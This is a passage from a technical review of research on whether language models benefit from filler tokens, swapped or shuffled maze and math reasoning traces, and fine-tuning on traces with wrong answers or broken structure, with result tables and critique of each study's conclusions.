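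The large, well-controlled gains all come from arithmetic, equations and questions that combine a few known facts, where the answer is only a word or a number. Greenblatt doesn't know whether filler helps with any part of a competition problem other than the arithmetic. On broad multiple-choice tests, Lanham and colleagues found no gain, and Jang and colleagues found almost none in their largest models. Those models are older or smaller than the ones that gained most on other tasks, so we don't know whether Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro would gain on such tests. The evidence shows that some models can use filler without special training, but not that filler improves their answers in general.

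### Compared with written reasoning

Even when filler helps, it gives a model only a small part of the improvement it gets from writing out its reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it answered immediately, 51.0% with filler, and 90.6% when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. The gain from filler was about an eighth of the gain from reasoning.

The difference is also large on questions that require chaining facts. With reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of them correctly, and more than 95% of the four-step ones. No model scored more than slightly above chance on four-step questions without reasoning, whatever filler it was given.

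## Models trained from scratch on corrupted traces

Outsiders can't inspect the data that Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek V3 learned from, so it is hard to say why these models benefit from filler. Training a small model from scratch on computer-generated problems avoids this difficulty, because researchers know every trace the model learned from and can use a program to check every trace it writes. The maze and school-mathematics studies both trained models this way on swapped traces. Compared with training on no traces, this gave far better results in mazes and slightly worse results in school mathematics.

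### Search records as traces

The maze experiments use records of A* search, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. The algorithm keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell, it adds the number of steps taken from the start to the number that would remain if there were no walls. It explores the cell with the lowest total, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

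In "Beyond A*", Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) turned these steps into training text for a model. Their example is a 3×3 maze with its start at (0, 2) and goal at (1, 0). "Create" adds a cell to the list, and "close" marks it as explored. The first two numbers give the cell's position, and the numbers after each "c" give the steps taken and the estimated steps remaining.

| Line of the trace | What the search does |
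|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Lists the start: 0 steps taken, at least 3 to go |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Lists its only free neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Explores that cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Lists one of two new neighbours |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Lists the other, which has the same total |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Explores the first of the two |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Lists the goal |
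| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Reaches the goal and stops |

After the trace comes the plan, which is the path itself: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0).

Models that learned to write the trace before the plan found shortest paths more often than larger models trained on plans alone, even when the larger models had ten times as many training examples. The plan-only models did especially badly with 100,000 training mazes or fewer. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the advantage to computation the model does while writing the search trace.

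Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, found an advantage that this can't explain. During training, they randomly removed parts of the traces: sometimes all the "close" lines, sometimes the costs as well, sometimes also some of the "create" lines, and occasionally the whole trace. They counted a 30×30 maze as solved if any of 64 sampled answers was a shortest path. When the model wrote a trace first, it solved 97.6% of mazes, compared with 93.3% for a model trained on complete traces. When they made it skip the trace, it solved 80.0%, compared with 30.0% for a model trained on plans alone.

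In that last comparison, neither model writes anything before the plan, so the 50-point difference must come from training. A model can therefore learn something from traces and still use it when it writes none. The shortened traces left out parts of the A* search but still described the right maze, so the result doesn't show that a trace's content is unimportant.

### Traces from the wrong maze

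Valmeekam and colleagues directly tested whether the content of the traces matters. They trained models from random weights, using the design of Alibaba's smallest Qwen2.5 model with the vocabulary cut to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. Each training set contained 500,000 mazes on a 30×30 grid. One set used Wilson mazes, whose corridors never form loops, so only one route connects any two cells. The other used "Searchformer-style" mazes, named after a model by Lehnert and colleagues, which have random layouts with walls on 30 to 50% of the cells. Each set also had a version with swapped traces.

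A validator program replays each trace a model writes. It keeps its own lists of open and closed cells and rejects the trace at the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that the search never listed. It also rejects a trace that doesn't reach the goal or that leads to a different plan from the one the model gives. It checks the plan separately and accepts any path from start to goal through free cells, even if a shorter one exists.

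The table gives the percentage of correct plans on 1,000 mazes of each type. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops either, while Drunkard mazes are caves carved by a random walk.

| Training set | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
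| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%. The model trained on correct traces scored 3.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 test mazes. The model trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces. Most failed because the model closed a cell it had never listed or walked into a wall, as one would expect from a search of a different maze.

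The advantage of swapped over correct traces is much larger for the models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, and it held up when training was repeated. With different initial weights, the swapped model solved 87.8% of the Drunkard mazes, while the model trained on correct traces solved 66.3%. With a new random pairing of mazes and traces, the swapped model solved 92.5%. Valmeekam and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on these mazes without traces, so we don't know how much of the swapped model's 95.4% is due to the swapped traces.

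Models trained on correct traces can probably do better than 56.2%. On mazes where only one output counted as correct, Lehnert and colleagues' models reproduced the whole trace and plan with every token correct more than 90% of the time, though the two studies used different model designs and different versions of the task.

Errors in the text of the traces suggest one reason for the gap, though Valmeekam and colleagues did not test this explanation. Across all five maze types, 31.1% of the traces from the Searchformer-style model with correct training traces contained malformed text, compared with 4.5% for the swapped model. A model that has learned to search a given maze must keep track of that maze for thousands of tokens, and an unfamiliar layout can cause it to make mistakes. Some traces ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a valid plan. The swapped model can write the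 same familiar kind of trace for any maze, so it is more likely to reach the plan without such errors.

### Mixed traces, rewards and length

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes and varied the share of swapped traces. As that share grew, accuracy fell at first, then rose again, and with all traces swapped it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces. If correct traces teach a useful procedure, accuracy should have fallen steadily. The table gives results on Wilson mazes for three of the mixtures, before and after a round of reinforcement learning.

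| Share of traces swapped | Correct plans before (%) | Valid traces among correct plans before (%) | Correct plans after (%) | Valid traces among correct plans after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 64.7 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 |
| Half | 61.8 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 73.6 |
| Three quarters | 60.0 | 30.3 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

Their view that traces help by being consistent makes sense if a model trained on a mixture has to learn two skills, finding the plan from a trace that fits the maze and finding it despite a trace that doesn't. Each skill then gets only part of the training data. In the half-swapped model, most correct plans followed valid traces even though only half of the training traces were correct. A trace that fit the maze may still have been more likely to lead to a correct plan.

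Reinforcement learning improved the models trained on every mixture, and the one with the most swapped traces improved most. The models trained on 500,000 mazes also improved. On Wilson mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% for the model with correct traces and from 83.3% to 99.5% for the model with swapped traces. On Searchformer-style mazes, the model with correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans that followed valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On Wilson mazes, that share stayed at about 98%. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's answers while its traces are valid less often, although this doesn't always happen.

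Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether the length of a model's trace reflects the difficulty of the problem, which they measured by the length of the trace A* produces. For the Wilson model with correct traces, the rank correlation between the model's trace length and A*'s was 0.98 on Wilson mazes and 0.02 on Searchformer-style ones. They also gave the model 100 grids with nothing blocking the way to the goal. It solved 5 of them, and in many cases it kept writing until it reached its length limit.

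They conclude that trace length depends more on how unfamiliar a problem is than on how hard it is. On familiar mazes, though, length tracked difficulty almost perfectly, because the model was imitating an algorithm that takes longer on harder mazes. Trace length is therefore a poor guide to difficulty mainly on problems unlike the training data.

### School mathematics that a program can check

Puduppully and colleagues, including Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati, who also worked on the maze study, applied the method to iGSM, a set of artificial word problems. In their main example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs there are in a salt marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is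 replaced by its remainder after division by 23.

1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

The problem also includes an irrelevant fact about walruses. A correct trace defines only the five necessary quantities, one per sentence, and gives each a letter.

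A checker tests whether the model defines every letter before using it, whether each step uses the right quantities, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question. A trace that uses the wrong quantity is invalid even if the result is the same. For example, manatees per marsh and glands per manatee are both 21, but the checker rejects a trace that adds the number of manatees to the ilea in step 4.

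Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and also tested them on longer problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answers 0 would score about 15%, because multiplication by zero is common in these problems.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
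| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Swapped, same number of operations | 81.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| First 75% shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

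The swapped model and the model without traces both solved every problem with four operations and almost every shorter one. On longer problems the swapped model did worse, scoring 66.4% against 84.6% at eight operations and 36.6% against 58.2% at ten. Beyond the training range, both models did little better than always answering 0. Matching the number of operations in the swapped trace to the problem made no difference, so the mismatch in length does not explain the swapped model's lower scores.

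The model trained on swapped traces wrote traces that had almost nothing to do with the question. For one problem about the bones of a shark and another about the animals in a newt enclosure, it wrote the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, changing only the letters, and then answered both correctly. During training, the question does not help predict what a swapped trace will be about, so training does not push a model to put its own results into the trace. A swapped trace therefore works much like filler, though the model writes it token by token.

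### Why a partly shuffled trace is different

The model trained with the first 10% of its traces shuffled matched the one trained on correct traces at every problem length, even though shuffling looks at least as destructive as swapping. The model trained with 30% shuffled solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model trained without traces. The checker rejected every trace from the two models trained on shuffled traces.

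Puduppully and colleagues replaced the opening sentences of each trace with a single block of the same tokens in random order and left the other sentences intact. In the manatee problem, a 30% shuffle scrambles the first two sentences, but the values 18 and 21 are still there, along with their letters, and the last three sentences use them as before. A 10% shuffle usually affects only one or two sentences, and the first sentence often just repeats a number from the problem.

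The block can also hold results that the model has worked out. In one example, a model trained with 30% shuffling wrote a long unreadable block and then used two correct values from it, 13 and 22, in its readable steps. The problem states the 22, but reaching the 13 takes two additions, so the model had done useful arithmetic by the end of the block. In another example, the model used the value 5 from the block where it needed 19 and got the wrong answer.

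The success of partly shuffled traces is thus good evidence that corrupted traces help because information survives the corruption. It is also an example of written tokens carrying results forward in a form that people can't read. The benefit fades as more of the trace becomes unreadable. When Puduppully and colleagues shuffled everything, the model did much worse than one with no traces. Some of the lowest scores occurred because models with 75% or more shuffled mostly failed to stop writing on problems longer than those in training.

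Valid traces can also include steps the problem doesn't need. Tian Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, saw the lack of such steps in their models' traces as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem, needed or not. At 15 operations, only 40.2% of its traces had no unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% with standard training. The training data was therefore a major reason the original models' traces had so few unneeded steps.

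Training on unneeded steps lowered accuracy at 15 operations from 98.8% to 86.5% but raised it at 23 operations from 58.0% to 68.7%. In second runs, accuracy at 23 operations was 67.0% with unneeded steps and 47.3% with standard traces. The models trained on unneeded steps may have done better at 23 operations because they had practised writing longer traces, but the study doesn't test this.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

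Models trained only on correct traces also write invalid ones, more often as problems become less familiar. In school mathematics, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on Wilson mazes whose A* traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct plans followed valid traces. On mazes with A* traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 51.8% did, and the share of all plans that were correct fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

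A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the trace is valid when a problem is harder than those in training. But the model was still much more likely to be right after a valid trace: Puduppully and colleagues' counts for problems with 23 operations imply that it answered correctly after 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones.

Many of the invalid traces also contained errors that didn't affect the answer. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. About half of these traces had visible faults, mostly text that the checker couldn't parse. In another 377, at least one step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those, the mistake didn't change the value, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values and many of them are zero. These traces aren't evidence that the model found the answer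 by another route, because the written steps still lead to it.

The swapped maze model's traces describe searches of other mazes, so no reader could derive its plans from them, yet 83.3% of its plans on Wilson mazes were correct. The model must have done the necessary computation in its hidden states, either at the positions of the irrelevant trace or while it wrote the plan. Even when the visible trace isn't a correct derivation, the model may have done useful computation, which Puduppully and colleagues say their experiments don't measure.

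### Why mazes and school mathematics disagree

Training on swapped traces raised accuracy by 73 points on Wilson mazes and lowered it by 6 points on school mathematics, compared with training without traces. The two studies used different tasks, models and training data, any of which could explain the difference.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes and word problems become harder in different ways. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, whereas a longer word problem needs more steps in sequence. If those steps don't fit into a forward pass, the model has to write down real intermediate results, which a swapped trace doesn't contain. This explanation fits the collapse on long word problems and the theorems on serial depth. However, the study doesn't test the explanation, which also doesn't account for why swapped traces helped so much with mazes.

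The answers also differ in length. An iGSM answer is one number, while a maze plan lists every cell on the path, so a model can work out some of the plan as it writes, using each cell to find the next. This alone probably doesn't explain how a model can solve a maze without a useful trace, because the model trained on plans alone had the same opportunity and solved only 10.0%. A long plan also provides much more feedback in training than a single number, which could help a model learn to use the token positions before the plan. Neither study varied the length of the answer.

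Maze traces often contain thousands of tokens, while the manatee trace has five short sentences. Thousands of extra positions might let a model explore many corridors in parallel, even if the tokens at those positions describe another maze. Puduppully and colleagues' test with matched operations doesn't settle whether this happens, because it matched the length of each trace to its problem without making the traces longer overall. A better test would replace the swapped maze traces with equally long rows of dots, which neither study did.

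The strength of the model without traces probably matters most, and here there is some direct evidence. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces in ordinary English. After training on plans alone, it solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes, and after training on swapped traces it solved 98.0%. On Drunkard mazes, the scores were 61.5% and 38.1%. They stress how far the swapped model improved on the original model's 1.3%, but training on plans alone improved it just as much. With a strong baseline, the swapped traces gave no benefit on Wilson mazes, just as in school mathematics. (Valmeekam and colleagues point out that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before.)

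The small maze model that scored 10.0% may therefore have failed because it learned too little, rather than because mazes are impossible to solve without a trace. It saw each of its 500,000 training mazes about four times, while the school-mathematics models trained on about 51 million problems, all newly generated. Lehnert and colleagues' finding that models trained on plans alone improve with more data is consistent with this explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues did not vary the amount of data for their model without traces, so we don't know how much of the 73-point gain would remain if that model had more data.

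When data is scarce, the traces may supply some of the missing information. A trace of the wrong maze is still a valid search of some maze, so it contains thousands of examples of which cells are neighbours and how far apart cells are. Su and colleagues' model did well even without writing a trace, which shows that training on traces can have a lasting effect, although its traces belonged to the right mazes. A school-mathematics model trained on 51 million problems needs this information less, and learning to write unrelated sentences may take up capacity it could otherwise use for arithmetic.

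This explanation is also untested for swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues could test it by making their swapped model give its plan without writing a trace first. If it still solved most Wilson mazes, the benefit would come from training. If its accuracy fell towards 10%, the model would need the irrelevant trace while it answers. However, a model that has always written a trace first might also fail because the prompt was unfamiliar. Su and colleagues avoided that problem by omitting the whole trace from a small share of their training examples.

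## Pretrained models fine-tuned on wrong traces

In practice, most models that learn from traces have already learned to read, calculate and solve problems during pretraining. When researchers fine-tuned such models on traces with wrong steps, wrong answers or random digits, accuracy often fell surprisingly little. This is weaker evidence about what traces teach than it seems, because the models could already do much of what the tasks required.

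### Questions whose steps a program can check

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) used questions that a simple rule splits into two steps. One question lists facts about Morus Hasratyan's career and asks who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The trace first classifies how the two periods of employment are related ("during"), then retrieves the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, which gives the answer.

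The researchers made the incorrect traces by pairing a wrong category and a wrong fact with the correct answer. One model trained on these traces classified the relation as "overlap", cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on three data sets. CoTemp has questions about overlapping periods like the one above, MARCO has questions people typed into Microsoft's search engine, and bAbI has short artificial stories. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, except in the last two columns, which give the percentage of correct steps for models trained on correct traces and for models trained on incorrect traces, in that order.

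| Data set and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Right category | Right fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 47.1 / 20.4 | 79.0 / 56.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 39.1 / 18.8 | 79.4 / 73.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 60.0 / 21.6 | 81.2 / 75.5 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 60.4 / 6.9 | 40.6 / 52.5 |
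| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 59.9 / 20.0 | 21.4 / 43.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 60.6 / 17.8 | 24.7 / 0.0 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 61.7 / 3.5 | 24.7 / 0.0 |

Fine-tuning on incorrect traces led to clearly better answers than fine-tuning on correct ones for the two smaller models on CoTemp, but worse answers for both models on MARCO and for Llama on bAbI. For Qwen on bAbI, the two conditions differed by only three questions out of 376. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on CoTemp, the difference was small and could be due to chance.

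Training on answers alone usually did as well as training on either kind of trace. Training on incorrect traces did clearly better than training on answers alone in only one of the seven cases, Qwen on MARCO. Qwen scored only 3.4% there after training on answers alone, while the smaller Llama scored 33.4%, so Qwen may have had trouble with the form of the answer rather than with the questions. Even after training on correct traces, the models often chose the wrong category, which may have misled them and lowered their scores on CoTemp.

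Qwen's result on bAbI is the clearest evidence that a model can answer correctly without using its trace. After training on incorrect traces, Qwen never retrieved the right facts but answered 95.2% of the questions correctly. On the other two data sets, models trained on wrong facts still named the right fact 44% to 75% of the time, so many of their traces contained the information they needed.

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct steps and correct answers went together in the smaller models trained on incorrect traces. They found no statistically significant link and concluded that the two are independent. The test can't establish independence, because it could miss a weak link, and Llama's result was not far short of significance.

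They suggest that the models learn the structure of the traces and ignore their meaning. But training on answers alone worked about as well, so the models may have gained nothing from the structure either.

### What a wrong trace could teach

When a wrong trace does help a pretrained model, there are several possible reasons, and each calls for a different comparison.

- **The trace teaches a form**, such as working at length and checking results. Researchers can test this by breaking the order of the steps while keeping their content, or by changing the content while keeping the order.
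- **The trace is close to what the model would write anyway**, which makes it easier to learn from. To test this, researchers can give the same solution in different words.
- **Most of its steps are right, although the final answer is wrong.** The test is to compare such traces with equally close ones that are wrong throughout.

The last explanation depends on correctness, so it isn't a distributional effect. But researchers can easily mistake it for one if they judge a trace only by its final answer.

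### Closeness to the model's own text

A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

p(text | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Training loss is the average negative logarithm of these token probabilities, so a lower loss means the text is more predictable to the model. The loss at the start of training shows how close the text is to what the model would write.

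*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of training solutions. Humans wrote one set, all correct. Google's Gemma-2-27B wrote the other two, one with right final answers and one with wrong ones. On competition mathematics, the smaller Gemma-2-2B had a starting loss of 0.86 on the human solutions, 0.57 on Gemma-2-27B's right-answer solutions and 0.58 on its wrong-answer ones. These losses correspond to a typical probability per token of about 42% for the human text and 56% or 57% for the model-written text. Over 100 tokens, that gap makes the model-written text trillions of times more probable than the human text.

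The researchers also had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. The table gives the highest percentage of problems each model solved at any point in training. MATH contains competition problems, and MBPP contains short programming tasks.

| Test and model | Human-written | Wrong answers | Right answers | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 | 20 |
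| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 | – |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 | – |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 | 45 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 | 46 |

In every row, training on model-written solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on correct human-written ones. The gains on MATH are small and depend on using peak scores. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher peak score on MATH with the wrong-answer solutions, but its average was 15% with them and 17% with the human ones.

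The paraphrases are the best test of closeness to the model's own text, because they keep the human solutions' reasoning. They improved every result, and for Gemma-2-9B they worked best. But the paraphrased text was only slightly closer to the model's own. Its perplexity, which is lower for text the model predicts better, dropped by 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873.

Some of the gain from the paraphrases could also come from the model learning how to present an answer. In the example that Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase adds a closing line in the form that the prompt requests, "Final Answer: The final answer is π/16". The human solution gives the same result in an ordinary sentence.

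Text closer to a model's own output isn't always better for training. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models separately on two sets of solutions to the same 500,000 or so problems, one written by DeepSeek-R1 and the other by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. All the solutions had correct final answers. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's solutions and about 0.6 on gpt-oss's, yet all four models did better after training on the gpt-oss solutions. Across five mathematics tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.5% with them and 29.5% with R1's, and the other three models gained about 5 points.

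Average loss was misleading here because R1's text contains more routine, easily predicted tokens, such as those in simple sums. At words that direct the reasoning, such as "Perhaps" and "Thus", the losses after training were much closer, at 1.5 and 1.8. R1 also proposed new approaches more often without following them through, and the models trained on its solutions did the same. When Li, Xi and colleagues removed the 10% of R1 solutions with the highest share of steps containing words such as "Alternatively", the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.5% to 51.3%.

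### Right steps behind wrong answers

Chandra and colleagues checked twenty solutions from Gemma-2-27B by hand, ten with right answers and ten with wrong answers. Six of the solutions with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers had seriously flawed reasoning.

In one problem, a student must choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. There are 9 ways to do this. One solution split the problem into the right three cases but counted 6 ways instead of 3 in two of them and got 15. Another used overlapping cases and reached 9 by luck. A model could learn more from the solution with the wrong answer.

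To test solutions without such useful steps, the researchers asked Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed ones. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed the flawed solutions with solutions that reached the right answer and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

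| Training data | Accuracy on MATH (%) | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17 | 0.86 |
| Model-written, right answers | 23 | 0.57 |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19 | 0.58 |
| A quarter completely flawed | 18 | 0.55 |
| Half completely flawed | 14 | 0.59 |
| Three quarters completely flawed | 12 | 0.58 |
| All completely flawed | 8 | 0.59 |

The ordinary wrong-answer solutions and the completely flawed ones all ended in wrong answers, and their starting losses were almost the same. But training on the ordinary ones raised the model's score from 12% to 19%, while training on the flawed ones lowered it to 8%. Since closeness to the model's own distribution can't explain this difference, it is good evidence that the partly correct steps in wrong-answer solutions account for much of their value.

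*Shape of Thought* also has a possible confound. A model gets hard problems wrong more often, so solutions with wrong answers probably come from harder problems on average, and harder problems may be more useful in training.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that training on solutions with wrong answers had an even larger advantage on subjects outside the training data. They fine-tuned models on Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems, using either only solutions with right answers or only solutions with wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% on mathematics tests in both cases. On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, it scored 66.2% after training on the wrong-answer solutions and 51.4% after training on the right-answer ones.

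Tian and colleagues attribute this to the variety of errors, which they think keeps a model from learning narrow solution templates. But many of the solutions may not have contained much bad reasoning. They had another model sort the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions by type of error, and it put 2,599 in a category called "Evaluation System" and only 222 under calculation or logic. If the first label means what it suggests, most of these solutions were marked wrong because of how the researchers graded them.

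### Wrong digits and broken order

The strongest evidence that traces teach the form of reasoning comes from Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematics traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. This raised Qwen's average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. Fine-tuning it instead on a similar number of traces with wrong answers raised the average to 63.1%.

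They then changed different shares of the digits, keywords (such as "wait" and "let me think again") or steps in the correct traces. When they changed steps, they left the final written solution after the trace intact. The table gives the average accuracy for each share changed.

| Change | Average accuracy (%) by share changed |
|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | 20%: 64.5; 50%: 64.2; 70%: 62.0; 100%: 2.7 |
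| Sentences with keywords removed | 20%: 62.3; 50%: 65.9; 100%: 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 57.2; 100%: 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 53.5; 100%: 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 33%: 63.7; 67%: 52.0; 100%: 44.5 |

A fully shuffled trace contains every step of the correct one, so the loss of about 10 points, which erased the benefit of training, is due to order alone. Order matters because a model learns to predict each token from those before it. If a step uses a result that appears only later, the model learns to state results it hasn't derived. The model trained on shuffled traces referred to calculations it had never made, and over 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait". The school-mathematics models that tolerated partial shuffling were trained on traces in which only the opening was shuffled.

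Li, Cao and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The model trained on wrong-answer traces scored 3.2 points below the one trained on correct traces, which is a third of the 9.6-point gain from training. Differences of that size may also be due to chance, since removing a fifth of the keyword sentences lowered accuracy more than removing all of them.

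Content clearly matters when every digit is random. The model then had nothing consistent to learn about numbers, and its accuracy fell to 2.7%. When only 70% of the digits were replaced, about 37% of all digits still matched the original, because a random digit is right one time in ten. The model could apparently keep using the arithmetic it had learned in pretraining.

Of the three changes to structure, using steps from other problems hurt performance the most, even though each step came from a correct trace. The swapped traces that helped the small maze models also came from other problems, but each was a complete search. Li, Cao and colleagues mixed steps from many problems, so their experiment can't separate the harm of irrelevant steps from the harm of incoherent ones.

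Training on only the correct written solution, with every step of the trace deleted, lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 49.5%. Training on a standard set of short solutions also lowered accuracy, from 84.8% to 70.4% on MATH-500. The model's responses then averaged 515 tokens, compared with 3,972 after training on long traces. The form of a trace can therefore help partly by giving the model more tokens to compute with. But length alone wasn't enough, because the models trained on shuffled traces wrote even more than the one trained on correct traces.

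The harm from missing steps also depends on which model generated the trace. When Li, Xi and colleagues deleted a random 10% of steps, accuracy fell more for models trained on gpt-oss traces than for models trained on R1 traces, where it barely changed and sometimes improved. R1's traces contain more abandoned ideas, so fewer of the deleted steps mattered to later steps.

### Leaving out the middle

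A model can learn from incomplete traces, depending on which part is missing. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) kept the beginning and end of each trace and cut the middle, which removed about 20% of all tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science. The first two rows use traces from a set of 1,000 problems, and the last two use traces from a set of 100,000.

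| Model | Full trace | Beginning only | End only | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.9 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

Keeping both ends of the trace gave results 0.6 to 1.7 points better than keeping all of it. These gains are small, so the safest conclusion is that the middle added little. Keeping only the end gave the worst results for every model.

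Cutting steps at random did more harm than cutting one block. When Hwang and colleagues kept the same number of steps but chose them at random, Qwen2.5-32B fell to 70.9% and Qwen3-8B, on the smaller set, to 58.2%. Random cuts break the reasoning in many places instead of one. This fits the shuffling results, in which models learned less from a trace as more of its steps failed to follow from the ones before.

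The missing middle contains more than filler. Using other models as judges, the researchers classified more than half of the sampled middle steps in the smaller set as deduction and 14% as backtracking. The beginnings contained more planning, and nearly all the conclusions were at the end. The researchers suspect that much of the deduction belongs to attempts the writer later abandoned, but they didn't check whether individual steps were redundant.

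They also asked Claude and Gemini to shorten traces to about half their length without losing any essential steps. Training on the shortened traces lowered Qwen2.5-32B's average to 60.1% with Claude's versions and 49.6% with Gemini's. Paraphrasing helped in *Shape of Thought*, so rewriting by a model can help or hurt. Here the rewriting also compressed the reasoning, so it is a poor test of closeness.

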